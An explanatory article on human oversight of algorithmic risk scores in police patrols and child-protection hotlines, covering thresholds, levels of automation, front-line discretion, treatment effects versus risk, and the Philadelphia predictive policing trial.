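# Human oversight of algorithmic triage in police and social-service responses

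## How a flag becomes a police or social-service response

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or need when an agency lacks the capacity to respond to all of them. Police forces, call centres and welfare agencies have always done this in some form. A dispatcher with one free car, for example, sends it to a burglary in progress and leaves a stolen bicycle for the morning. Many of these agencies now use software for part of the sorting. An algorithm processes records and produces a flag, a signal that a place, person, report or call may need attention. The flag often comes with a risk score, a number or level that ranks cases by the estimated chance of a stated outcome, such as a burglary on a given block or serious harm to a given child.

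A flag can lead to a patrol, a home visit, an offer of help, a protection order or no action. Either an official or the system itself has to select the response.

### From data to recorded outcome

The process has five steps: data, flag, choice of response, action and recorded outcome. Different people work at each step, and many of them never meet.

The algorithms mostly use records that officers, call handlers and social workers made for other purposes. A developer, at a software company or inside the agency, chooses which records to use and which outcome the algorithm should estimate. *Policing Predictive Policing* (Ferguson, 2017) describes the simplest police version, in which an algorithm uses the types and locations of past crimes to produce daily or even hourly forecasts for particular city blocks, and officers patrol those blocks. The Los Angeles Police Department used a product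 of this kind, PredPol, from 2011 until the spring of 2020. Almost no one reviewed the forecasts before they reached officers, who saw them as 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map and used them to decide where to spend their time between calls.

Systems that flag people tend to put an analyst between the flag and the response. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes how the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave residents points for being arrested for, or merely suspected of, violence, theft or drug offences. People who appeared in five or more crime reports got extra points, even if they were victims or witnesses. District analysts then reviewed the points and could designate someone a "prolific offender", which led to closer police attention.

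When a teacher or neighbour calls a child-protection hotline, a call handler takes down the report and software computes a score from the family's records. The call handler and a supervisor then screen the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. If they screen it in, a social worker visits the family and writes up what she finds.

That write-up is the recorded outcome, and it can become data for later flags. If officers go where a forecast sends them and record what they see there, the next forecast depends partly on where they went, which creates a feedback loop. The Los Angeles police left arrests out of PredPol's data for this reason, but *Five Ethical Challenges* points out that other records have the same weakness to some degree, since some crime reports come from officers out looking for crime. Emergency calls come from the public, but in New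 Delhi, where police also use calls to forecast crime, they may come disproportionately from wealthier residents. Outcomes can also be missing for cases that got no response, because an agency that closes a report may never learn whether the child was safe.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose a hotline receives 100 reports in a week and the agency has staff for 30 visits. Ten of the reports concern children in danger, but nobody yet knows which ten. The algorithm scores all 100 reports, and social workers visit the 30 with the highest scores. The threshold is the score above which a rule applies, and in this case the rule is that a visit is required. It falls just below the thirtieth-highest score. Seven of the ten reports about children in danger turn out to be among those 30.

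| | Child in danger | Child not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Not visited | 3 | 67 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 23 families who had a visit when no child was in danger are false positives, and the three children in danger whom nobody visited are missed cases. Seven of the 30 visits, or 23%, found a child in danger.

At 23%, the ranking finds more than twice as many of the children as 30 reports drawn at random, which would include three of them on average. More than three in four visits still go to a family where there is no danger. Even a perfect score would produce 20 false positives, because the agency makes 30 visits and only ten children are in danger. The agency could reduce false positives by raising the threshold and making fewer visits, but it would risk missing more children. The threshold in this example depends on the number of staff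 rather than on any judgement about how much danger warrants a visit, so a family with the same score might fall below it in a busier week.

Developers usually summarize a score's accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen child who is in danger has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who is not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

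The example contains 900 such pairs (10 times 90). The order is certainly right in the 469 where only the child in danger was visited, and certainly wrong in the 69 where only the other child was. The remaining 362 depend on the order within the visited and unvisited groups, which the table does not show. The AUC could therefore lie anywhere between 0.52 and 0.92, and would be about 0.72 if the order within each group were random. An AUC describes the ranking across all possible thresholds, but an agency uses one threshold at a time, so two systems with the same AUC can miss different numbers of children in danger when the threshold is set at the thirtieth report. The AUC also does not account for how much worse a missed child is than a needless visit, or for whether a visit would do any good.

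### Four degrees of delegation

An agency that has a score must still decide how much of the choice of response to automate. The usual starting point is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which helps designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The model separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each of these to a different level. A triage agency can therefore automate the analysis completely and still leave the whole choice of response to its staff.

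Engineers have long used a ten-level scale to describe a computer's role in making a choice, from giving the person no help to acting and ignoring the person. Four levels are enough here: the system informs, recommends, sets a default that an official can override, or acts. In one of the 100 reports, a teacher has phoned about a six-year-old who comes to school hungry and today has a bruise on his arm. The report has the twelfth-highest score.

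If the system only informs, the score appears beside the call handler's notes but triggers no action automatically. She and her supervisor weigh it with everything else. Such a score can change decisions without anyone simply following it. In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), child-protection workers who could see a risk score did not investigate high-scoring children more often than workers without it, but outcomes for children improved and racial disparities shrank. The study attributes this to workers getting better at recognising low-risk families and shifting their investigations towards children who were at higher risk on dimensions other than the score.

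If the system recommends a response, her screen shows "visit within 24 hours" and she must accept that or choose something else. The developer has already set the threshold that turns the score into a response, and the file can now show whether she disagreed.

With a default, the visit goes straight into the schedule and takes place unless the supervisor overrides it, which may require a written reason and have a deadline. A supervisor who is too busy to look at the report leaves it waiting under a recommendation, but under a default has in effect sent a social worker to the boy's home.

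If the system acts automatically, it books the visit and assigns the social worker before any official has looked at the case. Someone may look at the case afterwards if the family complains.

The degrees matter at least as much for reports with low scores. Suppose instead that the boy's report had come sixtieth, and that he was one of the three missed children. If the score is only information, the call handler can still send someone because of what she heard in the teacher's voice. If the default is to screen out, the report closes unless somebody steps in to keep it open. If the system acts, the report may close without anyone having read it. An agency could treat high and low scores differently, making a visit the default above a high threshold and leaving every other report to its staff.

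In practice the degrees overlap. A recommendation that staff always accept works much like a default, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, makes such acceptance more likely. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four degrees are best read as a description of what a system's rules allow an official to do. What officials actually do has to be studied separately, and it also counts in the legal tests of whether a human took part in a decision.

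### Why front-line officials have discretion

The officials who now receive flags had considerable freedom before any software arrived. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which looked at police officers, welfare workers, teachers, judges and others who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that their decisions, taken together, effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature or head office intended.

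Lipsky gave several reasons why nobody manages to remove this discretion. Much of the work is too complicated to reduce to instructions, because a police officer cannot carry a manual for every hostile encounter. The public also wants officials to be compassionate and respond to the particular person, as well as to be impartial. And discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which in Lipsky's view lends legitimacy to the welfare state. Adding rules does not help much. Police officers see far more infractions in a day than they could make arrests for, and welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could apply only the most basic ones consistently.

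Lipsky did not think the results were always good. Heavy caseloads force officials into shortcuts, which at worst are favouritism and stereotyping. Flags reach officials who are already working this way. A forecast may send an officer to a particular box on the map, but she still largely decides whether to park there, chat to shopkeepers or stop young men.

Officials also find ways round rules that they think are wrong. Lipsky's best example is from US veterans' hospitals, which for a long time could not treat outpatients unless they were about to be admitted. Doctors apparently used this exception for people they never expected to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care openly, the number of patients under the exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months. Staff can get round an algorithm in the same way if it depends on categories they enter. Zouridis,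 van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, note that professionals who no longer make the decision can sometimes still steer it through the information they enter.

### When discretion moves to software designers

Some agencies have taken most of the choice away from front-line staff. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes two Dutch cases, the first of which is student grants. The officials who awarded them once knew many applicants personally and could decide more or less as they saw fit. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in from the mid-1960s, and to automate each step the agency had to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible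 for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986 the computer decided alone, and an official assessed the application only if the student objected.

The second case is speeding. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the matter. Under the system that followed, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency sends a fixed fine, normally without human intervention.

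According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion in such a system moves to the designers, who have to decide what a vague term in the law will mean in code. A wrong interpretation can affect thousands of people at once. For example, the designers of the student-grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court rejected.

Automation prevents officials' incidental observations, such as who arrived by car, from influencing decisions. But it can also exclude unusual circumstances. Drivers who could show that a traffic sign was missing once had a chance of a lower fine, but the new law removed that possibility. Bovens and Zouridis consider this rigidity arbitrary too, and they propose hardship clauses, a right to have a staff member assess one's situation, and public access to the decision rules. They also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions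 improved greatly when software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily, which suggests that keeping a person involved is not always safer.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to patrols and home visits. Bovens and Zouridis expected laws that tell officials to weigh a child's safety against a family's privacy to be much harder to automate than speeding laws, which have an if/then form that a programmer can copy. They left the question of policing open in 2002. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues still made no claims about traditional street-level work such as policing and social work, though they observed that algorithms already determined where some police capacity went. They also cited Jorna and Wagenaar's finding that front-line discretion in automated agencies had become hidden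 rather than moved elsewhere.

In 2014 a computer made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions by itself. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud or because the case had an international side and the database held too little information. Here a flag moved a case from automatic processing to a person, the opposite of what flags did in the hotline example.

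## What a risk score leaves undecided

In the hotline example, social workers visited the 30 families with the highest scores. Choosing families this way prevents the most harm only if the children in most danger are also the ones a visit would help most. Even a perfectly accurate risk score does not measure how much a visit would help each child.

Suppose an agency has one visit left today and two open cases. In case A, the child's chance of serious harm over the next year is 40% without a visit and 38% with one, perhaps because the family has already had a dozen visits. In case B, the chance is 20% without a visit and 8% with one, perhaps because the mother has just lost her home and a social worker can find her another. A perfect risk score puts A first, even though a visit would lower the risk by 2 percentage points in A and by 12 in B. This reduction is the benefit of responding, which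 statisticians call a treatment effect.

The type of response matters too. Suppose the agency can send either a police officer or an outreach worker, and B responds much better to the outreach worker.

| | No visit | Police visit | Outreach visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Case B | 20% | 17% | 8% |

If only a police officer is free, choosing B over A saves 3 points instead of 2, so the choice makes little difference. Nearly all of the gain comes from sending the outreach worker. An agency that sent police to every case could improve its ranking for years without finding this out.

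### The choice as a formula

Let pᵢ(r) be the probability of harm in case i if the agency chooses response r, and let pᵢ(0) be the probability if it does nothing. Let sᵢ be the severity of the harm, and cᵢ(r) the cost of the response, including its cost to the family. The agency chooses one response for each case so as to maximise the sum, over all cases, of

sᵢ × [pᵢ(0) − pᵢ(r)] − cᵢ(r)

without using more staff hours than it has. A risk score is at best an estimate of pᵢ(0), which is one term of the formula.

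*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) studies a simpler version with a single kind of response, which each person either gets or does not get. The best policy is then to predict how much each person would gain from the response and respond to those with the largest predicted gains first, until capacity runs out. If responses take different amounts of time, the agency also has to compare gains per hour. A five-hour outreach visit to B would save 2.4 points an hour and a one-hour police visit would save 3, so on a day with many cases like B, police visits might do more good in total.

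Ranking by risk gives the right order under some conditions, such as when every visit halves the risk. A visit would then cut the risk by 20 points in case A and 10 in case B, so the agency should go to A. Risk also limits how much a visit can help. A visit can cut a 5% risk by at most 5 points, so an agency that can cut the risk in case B by 12 points can pass over the 5% case, provided the harms are equally severe. A good risk score is therefore much more useful for ruling out low-risk cases than for choosing among the rest.

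Agencies may also rank cases by risk for reasons other than preventing the most harm. The law may require a visit whenever a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the family's history. An agency may think it owes its help to the people who are worst off, even if it can do less for them. An agency that ranks cases for such reasons has to defend the ranking on those grounds.

### Why benefits are harder to estimate than risks

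A developer can estimate risk from past cases and their outcomes, but to estimate the benefit of a response, she also needs to know what would have happened to the same cases under a different one. Each case gets only one response, so researchers compare groups instead. This works if similar cases received different responses for reasons unrelated to their prospects. But social workers visit the families they are worried about, so visited children may fare worse than unvisited children even if every visit helped.

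Past responses can also distort the risk estimates. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that rated hospital patients with asthma as less likely than others to be readmitted. Staff had been putting these patients in intensive care, and the better care lowered their risk. The same could happen to case B. If the agency has sent an outreach worker to every family like B for years, and its records show harm in 8% of such cases, the software gives these families a score of 8%. That is their risk with visits. If the agency then moves them down the list and stops visiting, their risk rises to 20%.

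#### Labels that record an agency's own decisions

A developer also has to pick a recorded event, or label, to stand for the harm. In child protection this is often removal to foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reported families to investigate, used placement in care within two years as one of its labels. The score in *Better Together?* also used removal, because its developers considered it one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's records.

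Removing a child is still the agency's decision. If its staff took children from poor families more readily than from rich families with the same problems, the score would reproduce that pattern and would appear accurate when tested against later removals. Comparing the score with data from outside the agency partly addresses this problem. In Colorado, higher scores were associated with more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment.

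Using removal as the label also makes it harder to measure the benefit of a visit. A child-protection agency normally investigates before it removes a child, so a visit makes removal more likely even if it also makes the child safer. A developer who judged visits by their effect on removals could easily conclude that the visits do harm.

A removal score also doesn't help much in choosing the type of response. As Wang and colleagues point out, a child could get a high score from the Allegheny tool because of poverty or because of abuse. Money or goods might solve the first problem, but the score is the same in both cases.

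#### Selective labels

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which an earlier decision, such as closing a report without a visit, determines which outcomes are recorded. For example, a lender learns who defaults only among the people it lent money to, and a court learns who commits a crime while awaiting trial only among the people a judge released.

Suppose a hotline received 20 reports about families whose records looked identical. In four of the calls, handlers heard something alarming that never reached the database. They sent social workers to those four homes, and the social workers found two children in danger. The other 16 children were not in danger, but nobody checked. The records therefore show danger in two of four cases, and the software scores the next family of this kind at 50%, although the rate across all 20 was 10%.

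Selective labels also undermine testing. If a developer calculates an AUC from visited families only, the result may not hold for families the agency screens out. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues), a study of judges' decisions to jail or release defendants, lists "constructing unbiased decision counterfactuals" among the conditions for getting value from machine learning. This means an analyst needs a credible estimate of what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

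Hospital records can help produce such estimates because they cover children whether or not a social worker visited them. Where cases reach supervisors more or less by chance, an analyst can compare strict supervisors with lenient ones. An agency can also choose some of its visits at random. Wang and colleagues recommend partial lotteries for scarce resources, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has a chance, because they think nobody can predict success well enough to justify a finer ranking. Such a lottery would also show what the response achieves. It would be hard to justify for a child who seems to be in immediate danger, but much easier for families near the threshold, where the number of staff on duty already decides who gets a visit.

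### When is prediction enough?

Although benefits are hard to estimate, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that policymakers can often decide without estimating them. They compare two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is considering paying for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because the umbrella does not affect the weather.

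They express the difference with a derivative. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is then

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the decision. For an umbrella, that value depends on how much it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the value of changing the outcome, and calculating it requires causal evidence. This term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, but it is the only one that matters for a rain dance, which has no direct value.

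Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They used insurance claims to predict death between one and twelve months after the operation, leaving out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They then simulated replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with eligible people of lower risk who had not had the operation. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for other patients, while postponing surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

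Wang and colleagues object that the simulation ignores differences in how much patients gain from surgery. Some recover faster than others, some survive with severe complications, and some would accept the risk for a chance of walking without pain. They also note that for every futile operation averted, about four people would lose their place because of a wrong prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the first point. They found that signs of need, such as physiotherapy and doctor's visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if the algorithm reallocates surgery only from the riskiest 1%.

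The surgery example is fairly convincing at that extreme because a patient with a few months to live cannot gain much from a new hip, whatever else is true of him. But Kleinberg and colleagues also list "predicting highest risk youth for targeting interventions" among their prediction problems, and that is much closer to the hotline. A young man at high risk of being shot has a lot to gain in principle, but whether a particular programme would help him is a causal question, which the READI Chicago trial later tested.

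Some decisions in police and social services depend mainly on a forecast. A call centre can staff its Saturday night shift from a forecast of calls, because the size of the shift will have little effect on how many people ring. A home visit is different, because its value lies almost entirely in changing what happens to the child.

#### The case against prediction as the goal

Wang and colleagues claim that umbrella problems, where one can find the best intervention without causal modelling, are rare, and say they came across none in their analysis. They criticize what they call predictive optimization, which means making decisions about individuals based on machine-learned predictions of their futures. The definition covers hotline scores but not PredPol, which makes forecasts about places. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, chose eight consequential systems for close study,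 and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws on their list in each system. The first flaw is the gap between predicting and intervening. For example, tutoring will not keep a student who is likely to drop out because he is moving to another city.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is justified before anyone uses it. In their 2023 draft, they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract published in 2024 they wrote that it fails "on its own terms".

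Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues made a related argument in *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) about the risk assessments that American courts, prisons and probation services use. They thought the debate, which was mostly about accuracy and racial bias, had neglected the purpose of the assessments. Tools from the 1970s relied on fixed facts such as age and criminal record, which predict reoffending fairly well but can't be changed. A score built on them can be a reason not to release someone, but it gives a probation officer little idea of how to help them. Later tools added factors such as employment and drug use. Many of these predict less well, but an officer can try to change them.

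A factor that predicts an outcome may not cause it. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Prins and Reich. Intensive policing leads to more arrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment therefore predicts arrest, so an official might send resentful people to therapy. The arrests would continue because intensive policing, not resentment, was causing them. Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to find promising factors, then running randomized trials to see which responses work.

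Studies can overturn the assumption that supervision does more good when it is more intensive or when the offender is higher-risk. In Philadelphia, a randomized trial found that low-intensity supervision in the community reduced new crime by low-risk offenders more than intensive supervision did. A Florida study, which matched similar defendants instead of randomizing, found that electronic monitoring reduced new crime least among violent offenders, presumably the people a judge would most want to monitor.

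Both sides accept that some decisions need causal evidence and disagree mainly about how many. For home visits, offers of help and most patrols, the critics seem right, because the response is meant to change the outcome. But the trials they want are scarce. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey in which randomized experiments made up only 16% of evaluations of American criminal-justice programmes. Many agencies will have a risk score long before they have a good estimate of how much the response helps.

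### A test of targeting by risk

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) measures what an agency loses by using risk as a stand-in for benefit. The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural research organisation, had run two trials of emails and texts reminding students to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In the 2017 trial, a randomly chosen half of 25,167 community-college students received the reminders, which raised renewals by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

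Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the university could have reminded only half the students. Because the trial assigned reminders at random, they could estimate the result of any rule for choosing that half.

| Rule for choosing half the students | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Least likely to renew without a reminder | Renewals rise from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone |
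| Chosen at random | Half of the gain |
| Largest benefit, estimated with a causal forest | Renewals rise to 41.2%, about 68% of the gain |
| Largest benefit, estimated from baseline risk and a simple model | About 75% of the gain |

The first rule, which is what most people would mean by targeting students at risk, did worse than chance. Students who were very unlikely to renew were also unlikely to respond to a text message. The reminders worked best on those who were already fairly close to applying.

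The causal forest is a machine-learning method that splits people into many small groups and compares treated and untreated members of each. Its estimates were noisy even with 25,167 students. The simpler model did better by combining a prediction of how likely each student was to renew without a reminder with the assumption that a reminder shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Under that assumption, a reminder that takes one student from 50% to 56% takes another from 5% to only about 6%, so the university should start with students who have a middling chance of renewing. The best rule used a risk prediction, but it took a trial to show how benefit varied with risk.

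Home visits may not follow the same curve. Texts are cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they put any students off applying, whereas an investigation can frighten a family. A more intensive response might also help the people at highest risk the most. Noise would also be a greater problem, because the Colorado trial in *Better Together?* had only 4,681 children and measured much rarer events. That trial suggests another way to bring benefit into the decision. One explanation *Better Together?* gives for its results is that social workers saw a risk score and then judged for themselves whether a visit would make a difference.

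### Better prediction or more visits

An agency with money to spend could improve its software or hire more staff. Perdomo compares the two by dividing the gain from a small increase in capacity by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. He calls the result the prediction-access ratio. When benefits follow a normal distribution and a linear model, the ratio is

γ / α

where α is the share of the population that the agency can reach, and γ is the square root of the share of the variation in benefits that its predictions explain.

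Suppose a mentoring scheme has places for 1% of a city's teenagers, and its software explains 9% of the variation in how much they would gain. The ratio of the benefit from a step in capacity to the benefit from a step in prediction is 0.3 / 0.01, or 30. The city should therefore add places first, unless a step in capacity costs more than 30 times as much as a step in prediction. If the benefit is all-or-nothing, such as getting a job, Perdomo's formula for that case gives a ratio of about 150. Intuitively, an extra place helps an extra person, while a better prediction only moves an existing place to someone who would gain a bit more from it.

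The advantage shrinks as capacity grows. The hotline visits 30 families in every 100, so if its predictions were equally good, its ratio in the linear model would be only 1, and the cheaper improvement would be the better choice. The 9% may also be too high. Perdomo notes that simple models of people's life outcomes usually explain at least a single-digit percentage of the variation, but benefits are harder to predict than outcomes.

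*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies the same ratio to agencies that try to find the people in greatest need. An agency with limited capacity can miss many of these people even if its predictions are perfect. If it can screen only 5% of the population and 10% are in the group it wants to find, it will miss at least half of that group.

Perdomo's model covers responses that do most people good, such as vaccinations, cash transfers and tutoring, and assumes that the agency knows its costs and can estimate benefits directly. It does not cover responses that may do harm, which is an important limitation for police and child protection. Facebook, for example, has used an algorithm to flag users who may be at risk of suicide, and a flag can lead to a visit from the police. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that people with untreated mental illness are sixteen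 times more likely than others to be killed in encounters with police. Doubling the number of such visits could make things worse. Perdomo notes that when a response can be harmful, prediction can also be used to identify the people who should not get it.

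## Crime forecasts for places and what officers do there

In 2015 and 2016, police in Philadelphia tested three ways of responding to the same kind of crime forecast. Some districts only told officers about the forecasts, some sent a marked car to the forecast area, and others sent an unmarked car. The trial is one of very few to vary the response instead of the software, but there was too little crime to show which response worked best.

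### From crime records to squares on a map

Philadelphia used a program called HunchLab, which divided the city into cells of 500 by 500 feet, each little more than a city block. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) describe how it ranked them in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*. The software was trained on several years of crime records to estimate whether a crime would happen in each cell, using a long series of decision trees that each corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. It then converted the results into expected crime counts. An expected count of 0.02 property crimes for a shift, for example, means one crime in every 50 such shifts on average. Finally, the software mapped the cells with the highest counts.

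HunchLab's inputs included recent crimes in and around a cell, because offenders often return to the same few streets. It could also use the time of day, the density of bus stops and schools, and the income and rents of local households. It had a separate model for each type of crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues could not find out which inputs mattered most, because the log files were no longer available after ShotSpotter, another police technology company, bought HunchLab in 2018.

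Officers got a map, valid for eight hours, with three squares on it. It had no instructions on whether to park there, talk to residents or stop people.

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, but place forecasting has continued elsewhere. An account of a US National Academies workshop describes predictive analytics as now "commonly embedded in everyday systems of policing". At the workshop, Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the Philadelphia experiment, argued that the police response is even more essential than the analytics.

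### One forecast, three responses

Philadelphia has 22 police districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues left out the airport and the district with the least crime, then sorted the other 20 into groups of four by crime, income and racial make-up. Within each group, they randomly assigned one district to each of the three responses and one to the control arm, so each arm had five districts. Police in the control districts worked as usual, without access to the software.

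From June to August 2015, the forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. The researchers randomized the districts again for a second phase, from November to January, when the forecasts covered homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault between 6 p.m. and 2 a.m.

In the awareness districts, officers heard about the three cells at roll call and gave them extra attention when they had time. The marked-car districts did the same but also assigned one marked car, usually with two uniformed officers, solely to patrol the cells. The unmarked-car districts did this with an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes. Both crews had instructions to stay in the cells as much as possible and answer calls there, but they could decide how long to spend in each cell.

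The trial also required two changes that made the software less accurate. HunchLab normally picks the cells with the highest counts wherever they are, but for the trial it had to pick three in every district every day, even the quiet ones. Its developers also added some randomness so the same cells would not come up day after day, because officers in another city had complained of boredom.

Officers could not stay inside a single block, partly because many of the streets were one-way. Ratcliffe and colleagues therefore counted crime in the three cells and all the cells touching them. In the control districts, these areas covered about 7% of the land and contained 68 of the 489 property crimes during the shifts (14%), about twice what one would expect from areas chosen at random. On four days in ten, a control district had no property crime during the shift, so any forecast would have failed.

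The table shows the estimated crime counts in the forecast areas during the shift, compared with the control districts.

| Response | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the effect of marked cars on property crime runs from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. Ratcliffe and colleagues still regard the 31% fall as modest evidence that marked cars work. Property crime was also lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, which suggests that the cars did not simply delay the crimes, but this difference was not significant either.

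A plausible reason why only the marked cars would help is that offenders can see them. In a separate study, Summers and Rossmo asked over 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time. 63% said they would offend at another time or place, and 23% said they would give up for the day. The unmarked cars were supposed to catch people in the act, but some officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise them.

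Even if the 31% is right, it amounts to about three fewer property crimes per district over three months, according to Ratcliffe's online summary, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*. A car on an eight-hour shift for 90 days works 720 hours, so each crime prevented took about 240 hours of patrol, not counting any benefit after the shift. The department paid nothing extra because it took the officers from general duties, but moving them may have slowed its response to calls elsewhere.

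The patrols were also less intensive than planned. Researchers rode in the cars on 101 shifts and recorded what officers were doing every 15 minutes. At least half of the cars spent less than four of the eight hours patrolling the forecast areas. Sometimes a crew made an arrest and nobody could replace them, or a car broke down. A police department that adopted the scheme permanently would have the same problems, so the estimates are probably a fair guide to what it could expect.

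### The official rating and the original paper

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-reduction programmes, classes the experiment as "Ineffective". It reports that marked cars reduced property crime by 46%, but that violent crime was 24% higher with marked cars and 56% higher with awareness patrols. It describes all three differences as statistically significant.

Ratcliffe and colleagues do not claim that any of them is significant. Their paper gives 46% as an estimate for the eight hours after the marked cars had left, and 31% for the patrol shift itself. CrimeSolutions seems to have taken the wrong number, and the paper's figures are the ones to use.

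The percentage increases in violence come from small counts. The forecast areas in all five control districts together had only 24 violent crimes during the shifts of the second phase. From that base, a 56% increase is about 13 more crimes across five districts in three months, and a 24% increase is about six. Ratcliffe and colleagues could think of no theoretical reason for an increase and advise considerable caution. CrimeSolutions has also published its review under the heading "No Effects". Neither label fits very well, because the trial was too weak to rule out a large effect in either direction.

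### Why the trial had so little statistical power

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated the power of the property-crime phase after it ended, using only the three forecast cells and not the cells around them. At least one property crime happened in the forecast cells on 15 of 450 shifts (3.3%) in the control districts and on six of 450 (1.3%) in the marked-car districts.

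That is a 60% reduction, but chance differences on a few afternoons could have erased it. Taylor and Ratcliffe estimated that if marked cars really did reduce crime by 60%, the trial had only a 14% chance of detecting the effect according to the standard formula, or 25% according to simulations based on the trial's own data. They then examined what would have improved that chance.

| Design | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
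|---|---|---|
| As carried out | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts, 5 controls | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts, half with marked cars | 32% | 63% |
| Forecast areas 5 times as large | 36% | over 99% |
| Forecast areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

The title of their paper refers to Pope Francis's visit in September 2015, which led the police department to interrupt the experiment. Without the visit, the property phase might have run twice as long, but this would have made almost no difference. Districts vary for many reasons, and studying the same ten for more days does little to establish whether the cars caused a difference between them.

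Larger areas make an effect easier to detect because they contain more crimes. Taylor and Ratcliffe's calculation generously assumes that crime grows in proportion to area and that one car has the same percentage effect however much ground it covers. Their simulations leave some room for error, though, since a 35% reduction would probably have been detectable in areas five times as large.

Vendors promote block-level crime forecasts as precise, but the smaller the area and the shorter the time a forecast covers, the harder it is to find out whether patrolling there does any good. Forecasts for larger areas would put more residents under police attention, and Taylor and Ratcliffe think researchers would then have to weigh the added police attention alongside any fall in crime.

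Other trials do not settle how officers should respond to a forecast. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. Taylor and Ratcliffe note that this trial also had low statistical power, since it could detect a fall in crime only if the fall was at least 30%. They also describe a trial by Mohler and colleagues in Los Angeles and Kent, England, which compared an algorithm's forecasts with those of crime analysts. The algorithm's areas captured about twice as much crime for their size as the analysts' areas, and in Los Angeles more patrol time was associated with less property crime. This is good evidence that the algorithm forecasts crime well, but the trial did not compare different police responses.

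The evidence is much better for ordinary hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on places with a long record of crime. CrimeSolutions rates it "Effective" for reducing crime overall. A department with a spare car has good reason to send it to a high-crime place, with or without a daily forecast. Philadelphia's results give little reason to think that announcing three forecast squares at roll call will achieve anything.

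### What Philadelphia's officers thought of the forecasts

Officers' views may help explain why some crews spent so little time in the cells. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019), in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, analysed notes from the ride-alongs. Many officers thought the forecasts were poor. Two complained that a homicide had happened a block outside a forecast cell, and that the cells had not moved in the days since, although the officers knew that one shooting often leads to another nearby. Others, including one who told the researchers that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life," thought prediction was impossible in principle.

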